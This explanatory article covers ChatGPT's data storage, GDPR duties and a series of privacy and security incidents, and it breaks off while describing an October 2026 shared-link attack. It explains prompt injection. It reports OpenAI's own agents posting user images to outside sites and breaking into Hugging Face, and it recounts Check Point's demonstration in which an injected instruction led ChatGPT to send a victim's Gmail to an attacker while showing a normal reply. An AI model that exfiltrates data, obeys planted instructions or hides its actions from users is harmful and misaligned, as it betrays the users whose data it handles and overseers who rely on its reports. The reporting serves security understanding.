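# Security and privacy risks of ChatGPT: data leakage, unauthorised access and data protection law

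## What ChatGPT stores and the terms of data protection law

ChatGPT is a chat service run by the San Francisco company OpenAI. People type questions or upload files, and a large language model writes the replies. The model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. The service's security and privacy risks are that information can reach someone with no right to it, or be used for a purpose the law does not allow. The information may be something a user provided or something about another person that was in the training text. Data protection law covers both. In Europe, the main such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018.

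### One message, from browser to history

Suppose a woman in Lyon uploads a photo of her blood test results to ChatGPT and asks what they mean. Her browser encrypts the question and the image with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in the address bar, and sends them to OpenAI's servers. Someone intercepting the traffic can't read either one, but can see how much data is sent and when.

The encryption that protects a message in transit ends at OpenAI's servers, because the software has to decrypt the text to work on it. By contrast, the operator of a messenger with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal, cannot read the messages. OpenAI encrypts content again for storage. For business customers, OpenAI (2026) specifies AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored data and TLS 1.2 or later for data in transit. In an ordinary personal account, OpenAI also controls the keys, so storage encryption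 protects the user if a disk is stolen but does not prevent OpenAI from reading the content.

According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), last updated on 24 August, the company's servers log a user's IP address, browser type and settings, and the time of the request, as well as receiving the message. OpenAI works out the user's general location from the IP address.

Next the server assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can read when it writes a reply. The model keeps nothing between requests, because its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, do not change while it answers. The software therefore has to supply everything relevant each time: OpenAI's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the picture, any custom instructions the woman has written, and details from her past chats if she has the memory feature on. If ChatGPT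 searches the web or her mailbox, the results go into the same window.

The model then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the server sends each one to her browser as it appears. For customers who use the models through their own software, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results of the computation on the machines that ran the model for up to 24 hours, so that it doesn't have to process a repeated prompt from scratch. Finally, the server saves the question, the picture and the answer in the woman's chat history, where they stay until she deletes them.

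### What else OpenAI keeps

ChatGPT can save an uploaded file, such as the blood test, in a separate store called Library as well as in the chat history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not delete the Library copy.

ChatGPT's memory is another place where it stores personal data. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older form, a list of individual "saved memories", and a newer one, a summary that ChatGPT keeps updating from past chats, Library files and linked accounts such as Gmail. If ChatGPT has saved a note that the woman is anaemic, she has to delete the note and the chat it came from separately. The summary she can see may omit things that ChatGPT still uses. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact without deleting its source. To get rid of the blood test, she would have to remove it from her chats,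 the memory summary, her saved memories, her Library and any linked account that also holds it.

Such a link, which OpenAI used to call a connector and now calls an app, lets ChatGPT read or act in another account. In business workspaces, OpenAI distinguishes apps that fetch passages when they are needed to answer a question from "sync" apps, which index material in advance once an administrator has authorised it. A passage that ChatGPT fetches becomes part of the conversation and falls under the workspace's retention settings, but the whole file does not. The original and the copy in the conversation therefore have separate retention rules. Disconnecting the app stops future access but, according to OpenAI, does not delete conversations that already used the data.

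OpenAI says it also collects names, contact details, login credentials, dates of birth, payment information, transaction history, device identifiers and, with the user's permission, precise GPS location. On the Free and Go plans it also records which ads people view, and it may receive information about their purchases from advertisers. Some of the data is about people who have never used ChatGPT. A user who connects an address book uploads other people's details, and OpenAI trains its models partly on public web pages, which name many people.

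Deletion normally takes effect within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal duties, banned accounts, and payment records. Users also cannot use deletion to withdraw chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified", meaning stripped of their link to the account, for use in training.

### Consumer, business and API accounts

How long OpenAI keeps content, and whether it trains its models on it, depends on the type of account. Business workspaces are the plans that organisations buy (ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare). Companies use the API (application programming interface) to send text from their own software to OpenAI's models. The settings below are as described on OpenAI's pages in late 2026.

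| | Personal accounts | Business workspaces | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on content | On, unless the user opts out | Off, unless the organisation opts in | Off since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in |
| How long content stays | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days; other storage varies by function |
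| Option for keeping less | Temporary chat: up to 30 days | A retention limit, on Enterprise | Zero Data Retention, with OpenAI's approval |

Individual users can opt out of training with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists as on by default for Free, Plus and Pro. Turning it off does not affect the chat history. The opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may still release the entire conversation for training. Voice mode and the full working environments of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, have separate switches. OpenAI may also train on content from sessions under Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even when the main switch is off.

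The opt-out also does not stop people from reading chats. OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors see consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve the models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI logs every such access.

For employees, the employer's access to their chats may be the more pressing concern. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* tells members that colleagues do not automatically see their chats and that usage statistics do not give administrators access to the transcripts. But the European policy says that administrators of a business account may access its users' content. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms and compares versions, recorded a change on 28 May in OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms. Previously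 only end users could view their conversations, but workspace administrators can now view, export and delete them. These statements are strictly compatible, since administrators can have the power to read a chat without seeing it by default, but an employee would be wise to assume that the employer can read everything. The 90-day minimum for Enterprise retention limits comes from OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), a guide for administrators revised in May 2026.

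OpenAI usually deletes the API's abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days, but it can keep other API data for longer so that programs can use it again. It stores conversation objects and uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and it stores replies from the Responses API, its main interface, for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines Zero Data Retention as an arrangement under which the company keeps no prompts or replies after it has processed a request. The exception is images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law obliges OpenAI to report them. Functions that need stored data still store it for customers approved for Zero Data Retention. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement for particular customers and models, with written notice,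 if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

### Where the data can get out

Data can escape from this system in four places, and a user's settings protect some of them much better than others.

The most familiar risk comes from the service itself. A programming fault can show one person's history to another, a thief can log in with a stolen password, and an employee can look at user data without good reason. These risks apply to everything in the history, the Library and the logs. Deleting data early, or never storing it, is the surest protection.

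The trained model is another, because it can retain passages of its training text that someone can then reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. If OpenAI trains on the woman's conversation and the model memorises part of it, deleting the chat from the database does not change the model's weights. Opting out of training prevents this for her future chats, but not for what other people have written about her on the web.

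ChatGPT can also leak data through its own actions. It can work as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a mailbox to finish a task in a series of steps, and any tool that can send data out can send the wrong data. An attacker may cause this by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or email that the model then follows as though the user had given them. Opting out of training does not reduce this risk, which depends on which accounts the user has linked and what the agent may do in them.

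Last, some traces remain visible even when everything works as designed, and the woman's account settings do not affect them. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt her traffic can still measure the size and timing of the packets that carry ChatGPT's reply, and those measurements may reveal something about the reply's subject.

### Security and privacy

To engineers, security means keeping information confidential, accurate and available, so that unauthorised people cannot read or alter it and authorised people can access it. Privacy concerns whether others collect and use information about a person in ways that the person has been told about and the law permits.

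A service can be secure and still violate its users' privacy. For example, a chat company might have encryption that nobody has ever broken and staff who open files only with permission. Its marketing department, with full authorisation, might then sort users by the illnesses they ask about and sell advertising targeted at them, without telling them. The company would be breaking the GDPR by hiding what it does and by using health data without explicit consent, even though no intruder had got in and no safeguard had failed.

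A security failure often raises a question of privacy law, because the GDPR requires organisations to protect the data they hold. The protection must be appropriate to the risk, so a break-in does not by itself prove a violation. The legal term is "personal data breach", which covers accidents as well as attacks. In its contract with business customers, OpenAI (2025) defines this as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them.

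### The GDPR in outline

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Even without a name, an IP address can be personal data if someone has the means to connect it to a person. An identifiable person's blood test results are personal data, and because they concern health, they also belong to the special categories that Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly, along with data on religion, sexual life, political opinion and similar matters. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, including storing them. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU.

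Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows its instructions. OpenAI can be either. When the woman uses her personal account, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin, as it is for everyone in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For users elsewhere, including the United Kingdom, the controller is the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

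If her clinic put the same blood test through ChatGPT Enterprise, the clinic would be the controller and OpenAI the processor. Under the contract, in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI must follow the customer's instructions and report a breach "without undue delay". The customer guarantees that it has given the notices and obtained the consents that the law requires, and it is responsible for settings such as retention periods. The clinic therefore has more control over the data than the woman has over her own account, and much more legal responsibility.

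A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and Article 6 allows six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. OpenAI relies on several of these for different uses of the same data. Under its European policy, it relies on its contract with the woman to process her question and answer it. If she is on a free plan and has agreed to personalised advertising, it may use her past chats to choose ads on the basis of that consent. For training, it claims a legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the controller passes a three-step test.

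Public regulators called supervisory authorities enforce these rules. They can demand documents, order a company to change or stop how it processes personal data, and impose fines. Every EU country has at least one, such as Italy's Garante or Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Under the one-stop shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the supervision of its cross-border processing. The authorities agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

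Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. Breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal basis or people's rights can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most organisational failures, including poor security, the limit is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage gives the higher limit in both cases.

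Many countries have followed the same pattern. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, with maximum fines of £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, has a similar list of legal bases and allows fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows fines of up to 5% of turnover and does not recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis.

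The United States has no general federal counterpart. California's Consumer Privacy Act, the best known of the state laws, mainly lets residents find out what data a business holds on them, have it deleted and refuse its sale. It does not generally require the business to establish a legal basis beforehand. OpenAI's terms differ accordingly. In Europe, the company asks for consent before it personalises ads. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, personalisation depends on the user's settings. The US policy also allows OpenAI to share limited information with outside marketing partners, a group that the European policy does not list.

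## Chats seen by people they were not meant for

A chat can reach unintended readers without anyone breaking in. An employee may paste a company's information into a chat, or a user may tick a box without understanding its effect. These disclosures happen when people the user did not expect read the chat, which is possible even if everyone involved follows the rules.

In a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, Tran, Lu and colleagues found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half reported discussing health with a chatbot, and over a third reported discussing their finances. The sample is too small to give precise figures for a service with more than a billion users.

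### Confidential work pasted into ChatGPT

The first case to draw wide attention was at Samsung, which in March 2023 allowed engineers in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, three of them had given it confidential material, according to the magazine Economist Korea. One pasted in faulty source code from a database of equipment measurements and asked for a fix. Another asked it to improve code that identifies defective equipment. The third transcribed a recorded meeting and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

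Samsung's material went to OpenAI, which at the time trained its models on consumer chats unless users filled in a form to object. Samsung had no contract with OpenAI that covered these chats and no practical way to get the material back. There is no public evidence that any of it later appeared in ChatGPT's replies to other users. Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, roughly a long paragraph, and in May 2023 it banned generative AI tools on company devices and networks.

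On 25 April 2023 OpenAI gave users a setting that turned off both chat history and training, and announced a business subscription under which it would not train on customers' data by default. OpenAI did not present either as a response to Samsung. The business plans have reduced this risk for employers that buy them, but an engineer who pastes code into a personal account still shares it with OpenAI under consumer terms.

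### Shared chats in search results

ChatGPT's share button creates a web page with a copy of a conversation, and anyone with the address can open it. For a time in 2025, users could also tick a checkbox when sharing to make the chat "discoverable". This let search engines index the page, so a stranger could find the conversation by searching for words in it. According to PogoWasRight's *ChatGPT Leaks*, a post on a privacy news site, users could read beside the checkbox that it allowed the chat to appear in web searches.

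The first reports, at the end of July 2025, were of about 4,500 ChatGPT chats searchable on Google. Days later, 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described a much larger set that a researcher had collected. OpenAI did not dispute the figure of about 100,000.

OpenAI withdrew the checkbox as soon as the first reports came out. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the feature "a short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations" and pointed out that users had to opt in by choosing a chat to share and then ticking the box. He also conceded that it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI said it was working with search engines to remove the results, but this would not delete the researcher's copy or any other copy made while the pages were public.

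Nobody knows how many of these chats users meant to publish. PogoWasRight doubts that all the users understood that search engines would crawl their chats and show them to other people. Some probably did not, but others may have wanted an audience. Indexing is a separate problem from attackers' use of shared links.

### Contractors who read and rate chats

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026, based on leaked internal documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations. OpenAI calls the work Project Lily internally. The contractors may see a whole conversation, and they rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. Some of the documents show them training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The number of conversations they have read is not public.

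The reviewers do not see usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. In *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI describes its detection as far broader than that of standard tools. But its page on the model warns that the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. The company also told Cox that sensitive details can get through.

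Even if a filter removed every name from a chat, the remaining details could identify the person. A reviewer who lives nearby might recognise someone who mentions a rare illness, a custody dispute and a job at the only hospital in a small town. The memory summary adds to the risk because it combines details from other conversations.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help pages do mention that employees and contractors have access. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users know this, telling Cox "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" is analysing the conversations.

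Constantin argues that European law had already settled the matter. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them. OpenAI therefore has to tell users about its contractors even though the contractors see no usernames. The ruling leaves open whether a help page is enough. The GDPR requires this information to be easily accessible, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the notice is not next to the training switch.

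Human review of chats is normal in the industry. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses people to improve its models. Constantin adds that it does so for users who have turned on the setting that allows it, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what personal information contractors see, although those working to personalise its AI may see some of it. ChatGPT's training setting is on by default, so most people whose chats are eligible for review have probably never decided whether to leave it on.

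### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can also make OpenAI keep and hand over chats that neither the company nor its users want to disclose. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users, to check whether it had reproduced their work.

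In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a stage called discovery, and neither may destroy likely evidence. OpenAI was deleting chats when users asked it to. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes in the case, ordered the company to preserve all its output logs and store them separately. Claims Journal (2025) reported that on 3 June OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to cancel the order, arguing that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the newspaper's demand "an inappropriate request that sets a bad precedent".

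OpenAI was right that having to keep deleted chats conflicted with its commitments to users. A woman in Lyon who deleted a chat about her blood test in June 2025 would have expected it to disappear within 30 days, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy because of a copyright dispute in New York. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In October, the company said the Times was still demanding that it keep a particular set of data from April to September 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

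The second dispute was about handing over chats. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers asked for a sample in July 2025, and OpenAI proposed 20 million anonymised chats. It then offered to search that sample and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works.

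On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and that the order did not affect business, education or API customers. OpenAI said it would comply while it continued to appeal.

The search would have found any chats in which ChatGPT had copied an article, but it could not have shown how common they were. The other conversations show what people ordinarily use ChatGPT for, which also matters to OpenAI's main defence, fair use, under which some unlicensed copying is lawful.

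OpenAI published its objection on 12 November in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It wrote that people use ChatGPT to "handle some of the most personal parts of their lives" and that the newspaper was demanding 20 million of their private conversations. In court, OpenAI estimated that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the copyright claims. By that estimate, almost everyone in the sample would lose some privacy in a case that did not concern them.

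Wang answered that two safeguards already dealt with the risk. OpenAI would remove identifying details from the chats, and a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it, would bind the other side. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not explained why these were insufficient. On 2 December, Wang refused to reconsider.

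Stein upheld both of Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his statement that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". He also rejected the proposal to search for relevant chats, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretap recordings, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. A district judge overturns a magistrate's ruling of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have ruled the same way.

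The safeguards make public exposure unlikely, since a lawyer who leaked a chat would face penalties from the court. They do less about the intrusion itself, because removing identifying details from 20 million free-form conversations is bound to miss some, and strangers will still be able to read what is left. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn’t be collecting all this data". This is partly unfair, because many users want their history kept. But a court can only order a company to produce what it has, and nobody could obtain the chats that OpenAI had deleted on schedule before the lawsuit.

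Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers also accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing, over two years, tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their content, and asked the court to penalise the company. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that at the beginning of November 2026 the publishers, who say 10.8 million of their works are at stake, were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide claims without a trial. The dispute at that stage was about fair use and no longer about users' privacy.

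### User images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on the internet. The agents were running in the company's training and testing systems, so the users had not asked them to do anything. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, company discloses new security incidents*, reported that some of the agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 instances in which they put images uploaded by ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites.

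OpenAI's statement appeared on the web page where it tracks its review of misbehaving agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying, "This is not an appropriate use of this data". OpenAI described the posts as "links that weren’t publicly listed", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. An unlisted link is hard to find by chance, but anyone who has the address can open the page. By the time of the announcement, the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was working on the rest.

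OpenAI has not said how many users the leak affected. Oreskovic counts 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the number might refer to users, each of whom could have uploaded several photos or videos. *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. Constantin writes that the leaks happened before OpenAI added safeguards following its July 2026 disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The count could rise, since OpenAI expects its review of the agents' logs to take months.

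The images came from personal accounts whose data OpenAI could use for training. Before training, the company removes account details, and a version of Privacy Filter then strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI says it cannot link the images back to the accounts.

A stranger who opened one of the links would not find the uploader's name attached. But if OpenAI can't tell whose images they were, it can't warn those people, and they have no way to find out. The filter also protects pictures much less than text, because a face can identify someone without a caption, and OpenAI did not list faces among the things it removed. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the data might still contain identifying information.

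Mills calls this the first publicly known example of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data. The Brussels Times wrongly calls it the first known security incident at the company to affect user data; a software fault had exposed users' chat titles in March 2023. Business and API data were excluded from training by default, but that does not protect a company from leaks by an agent it runs itself. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told Mills that such an agent, with access to sensitive information, could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out an instruction.

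### Settings that users did not understand

Some of the people in these cases had nominally given permission, so it is debatable whether their chats leaked. The Brussels Times wrote that the owners of the images had agreed to training, while Mills wrote that they had not opted out, which is consistent with a setting that is on by default.

The training setting gave OpenAI permission only to train on users' images, so posting them on a public website was a leak, however well the users understood the setting.

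The indexed chats are harder to classify because users chose to share them and ticked a box beside a note about web searches. Arguably, the chats did not leak, and no company could offer a publish button if later regret turned publication into a leak. But a person who shares a conversation about a divorce with a friend gains nothing by letting Google list it, so they most likely misread the box. "Accidental publication" is the more accurate term, and OpenAI shares responsibility because it chose the wording and could foresee the mistake. Stronger security would not have helped, but a warning that strangers could find the chat on Google might have.

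Human reviewers may read a user's chats without the user having done anything. Someone who has never opened the data controls has not agreed to let a contractor read about their depression, although OpenAI's published terms allow it. The law does not necessarily require their agreement, because OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for training, but it does require the company to inform them. If the notice is too hard for an ordinary user to find, the review takes place without their knowledge, and only OpenAI has authorised it.

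Tran and colleagues describe a stark disconnect between users' concerns and their behaviour. Users might know the risk and accept it, or they might not know that anyone else can read their chats. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by showing a sample of users the setting that allows training on their chats and asking who may read their conversations while it is on.

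## Software faults and account takeover

ChatGPT is a web service with servers, databases and a login page, like an online shop, and intruders can break into it in the same ways. They usually want a user's password or session token. The token is a long random string that the server gives the browser after login and the browser sends back with every request, so that the user need not log in each time. Anyone who holds the token can use the account without knowing the password. Some faults make the server send one user's data to another, which exposes the data without a stolen password or token.

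### The caching fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and explained the cause later that week. It was a fault in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers use to fetch data, and not an attack.

OpenAI keeps copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that its servers don't have to query the main database for every request. The servers share a pool of connections to Redis. A server sends a request over one of these connections, waits for the reply, and then releases the connection for reuse.

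If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the response, redis-py returned the connection to the pool with the response still waiting on it. The next request to use that connection, made for a different user, received the wrong response. Usually the leftover data were of the wrong type, and the second user got an error message. Occasionally they were of the type requested, such as a list of chat titles, and ChatGPT displayed them as the second user's own.

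At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server software, which accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests. This gave each connection a small chance of returning another user's data.

Besides the titles, users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window before the shutdown, the same bug could have shown another user the subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Full card numbers did not leak.

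That 1.2% is the share of subscribers active in those nine hours whose payment details might have been visible to someone else. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or clicking through to "Manage my subscription" during the window. OpenAI therefore believed that very few people's payment details had actually reached a stranger, though it gave no number. It also could not rule out that the bug had misdirected some data before 20 March.

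Users lost some privacy, and no change to their settings could have prevented it. OpenAI notified the affected subscribers, as the GDPR can require after a breach. It repaired the library and added a check that cached data belong to the user requesting them. The check should also catch other bugs with the same effect.

### Stolen passwords and keys

Thieves can also take over ChatGPT accounts without exploiting a fault in OpenAI's systems. Criminals spread programs called infostealers, often hidden in pirated software, that copy the passwords and session tokens saved in a victim's browser and send them to a seller. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that records traded by criminals over the previous year contained saved ChatGPT logins from more than 101,000 infected devices. Each login could give a buyer access to the victim's whole chat history, but the count does not measure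 how many buyers logged in.

Companies have an equivalent weak point in their API keys, the secret strings that identify their software to OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a customer's LiteLLM gateway, a program that sends an organisation's requests to several AI providers. The gateway is an attractive target because it has to hold the keys for all of them. Malicious code running inside the gateway searched its settings for provider keys, database logins and passwords. A stolen API key works without a second login step, so the organisation has to cancel it.

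### Breaches at suppliers and resellers

In November 2025 an attacker got into the systems of Mixpanel, a company whose software OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for API customers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. The attacker took names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but not chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

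OpenAI announced the breach the next day and said it affected API users. On 19 December it added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected, because they had sent a request to the help centre or logged in to the API website. OpenAI says it had already notified them along with everyone else.

The data stolen from Mixpanel is most likely to be used for phishing. A criminal who knows someone's name, email address and OpenAI account number can write a convincing message asking for their password. OpenAI warned its customers about this and stopped using Mixpanel.

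Attackers have also reached OpenAI through the programming tools its developers use. After a 2026 attack on the TanStack tools, OpenAI replaced the signing keys for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. These keys let a computer check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief could use them to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI also replaced the keys for its macOS apps after a compromise of another tool, Axios. The company found no malware signed with its keys in either case, and neither attack affected users' passwords.

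Many people use OpenAI's models through resellers, which forward their questions to the model and may keep copies. One reseller, 302.ai, offers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in a storage area that anyone on the internet could open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. The files also included customer-support conversations from a manufacturer of sex dolls.

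302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded them, but this does not rule it out. The leak did not involve a breach at OpenAI, but it could still expose any address that appeared in a chat log.

A similar app, Chat & Ask AI, had more than 50 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Its makers had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile apps, so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read the stored chats. A researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He extracted a sample of a million messages to analyse, and he reported the problem. Some users had asked for help with suicide.

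Resellers often buy from other resellers, so the customer may not know which companies handle a prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos to find out what happens to prompts along the way. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained bait, such as a password or web address that existed nowhere else, so anyone who tried to use it must have obtained it from the prompt.

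Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the bait revealed intruders at three companies that run AI models for others, none of which knew about them until Dragos got in touch. Middlemen were also reading prompts and passing them on to other companies, even when the request asked for Zero Data Retention. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses it sends requests to. A reseller's customer who asks for Zero Data Retention therefore depends on companies the customer may never have heard of to honour it.

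### Two flaws published in September 2026

Researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They combined a bug in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). From there they reached an internal OpenAI code repository, less than 72 hours after they began looking for a way in. They proved they had access by submitting a harmless change, then stopped. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* mentions only one employee's account.

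OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the report, according to Hacktron, and paid a bounty of $6,500. The researchers meant no harm, but the accounts belonged to real people. The case shows that AI has cut the time both attackers and researchers need to find and combine such flaws.

The other flaw let an attacker use a victim's session without obtaining the password or the token. The security company Check Point published its own account on 8 September. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) summarises that account.

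When ChatGPT runs a program, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, it does so in a container, a sealed-off environment on OpenAI's servers. The containers of different accounts should not be able to communicate, but all of them could reach the same internal service for downloading software packages. Check Point found that a program in one account's container could use this service to pass data to a program in another's.

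The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) lists a shared conversation, a malicious prompt and a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up by a user for others) as possible ways to do this. As in prompt injection, the attack depended on the model following the instruction. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT gave the victim a normal-looking reply while it fetched emails from the victim's linked Gmail account and sent them to the attacker's session.

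The attack reported in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) used the victim's own session, with the access the victim had given it, rather than a stolen login. OpenAI has closed the shared package service, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, so this route no longer exists. Check Point warned that other AI platforms may have the same design.

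### The shared-link flaw of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Parameter showed that an ordinary link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could let its author read the private chats of a person who opened it. The attack had to get past two standard protections.

ChatGPT's Preview feature turns code in a chat into a small working web page. Because the code could come from anyone, ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, a restricted frame with a different web address. The browser treats that frame as a separate website, so code inside it cannot read the ChatGPT page around it.

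The other is the content security policy, in which a website sends a list of the places from which the browser may load scripts. If an attacker slips a script into the page, the browser should refuse to run it because it did not come from a listed place.

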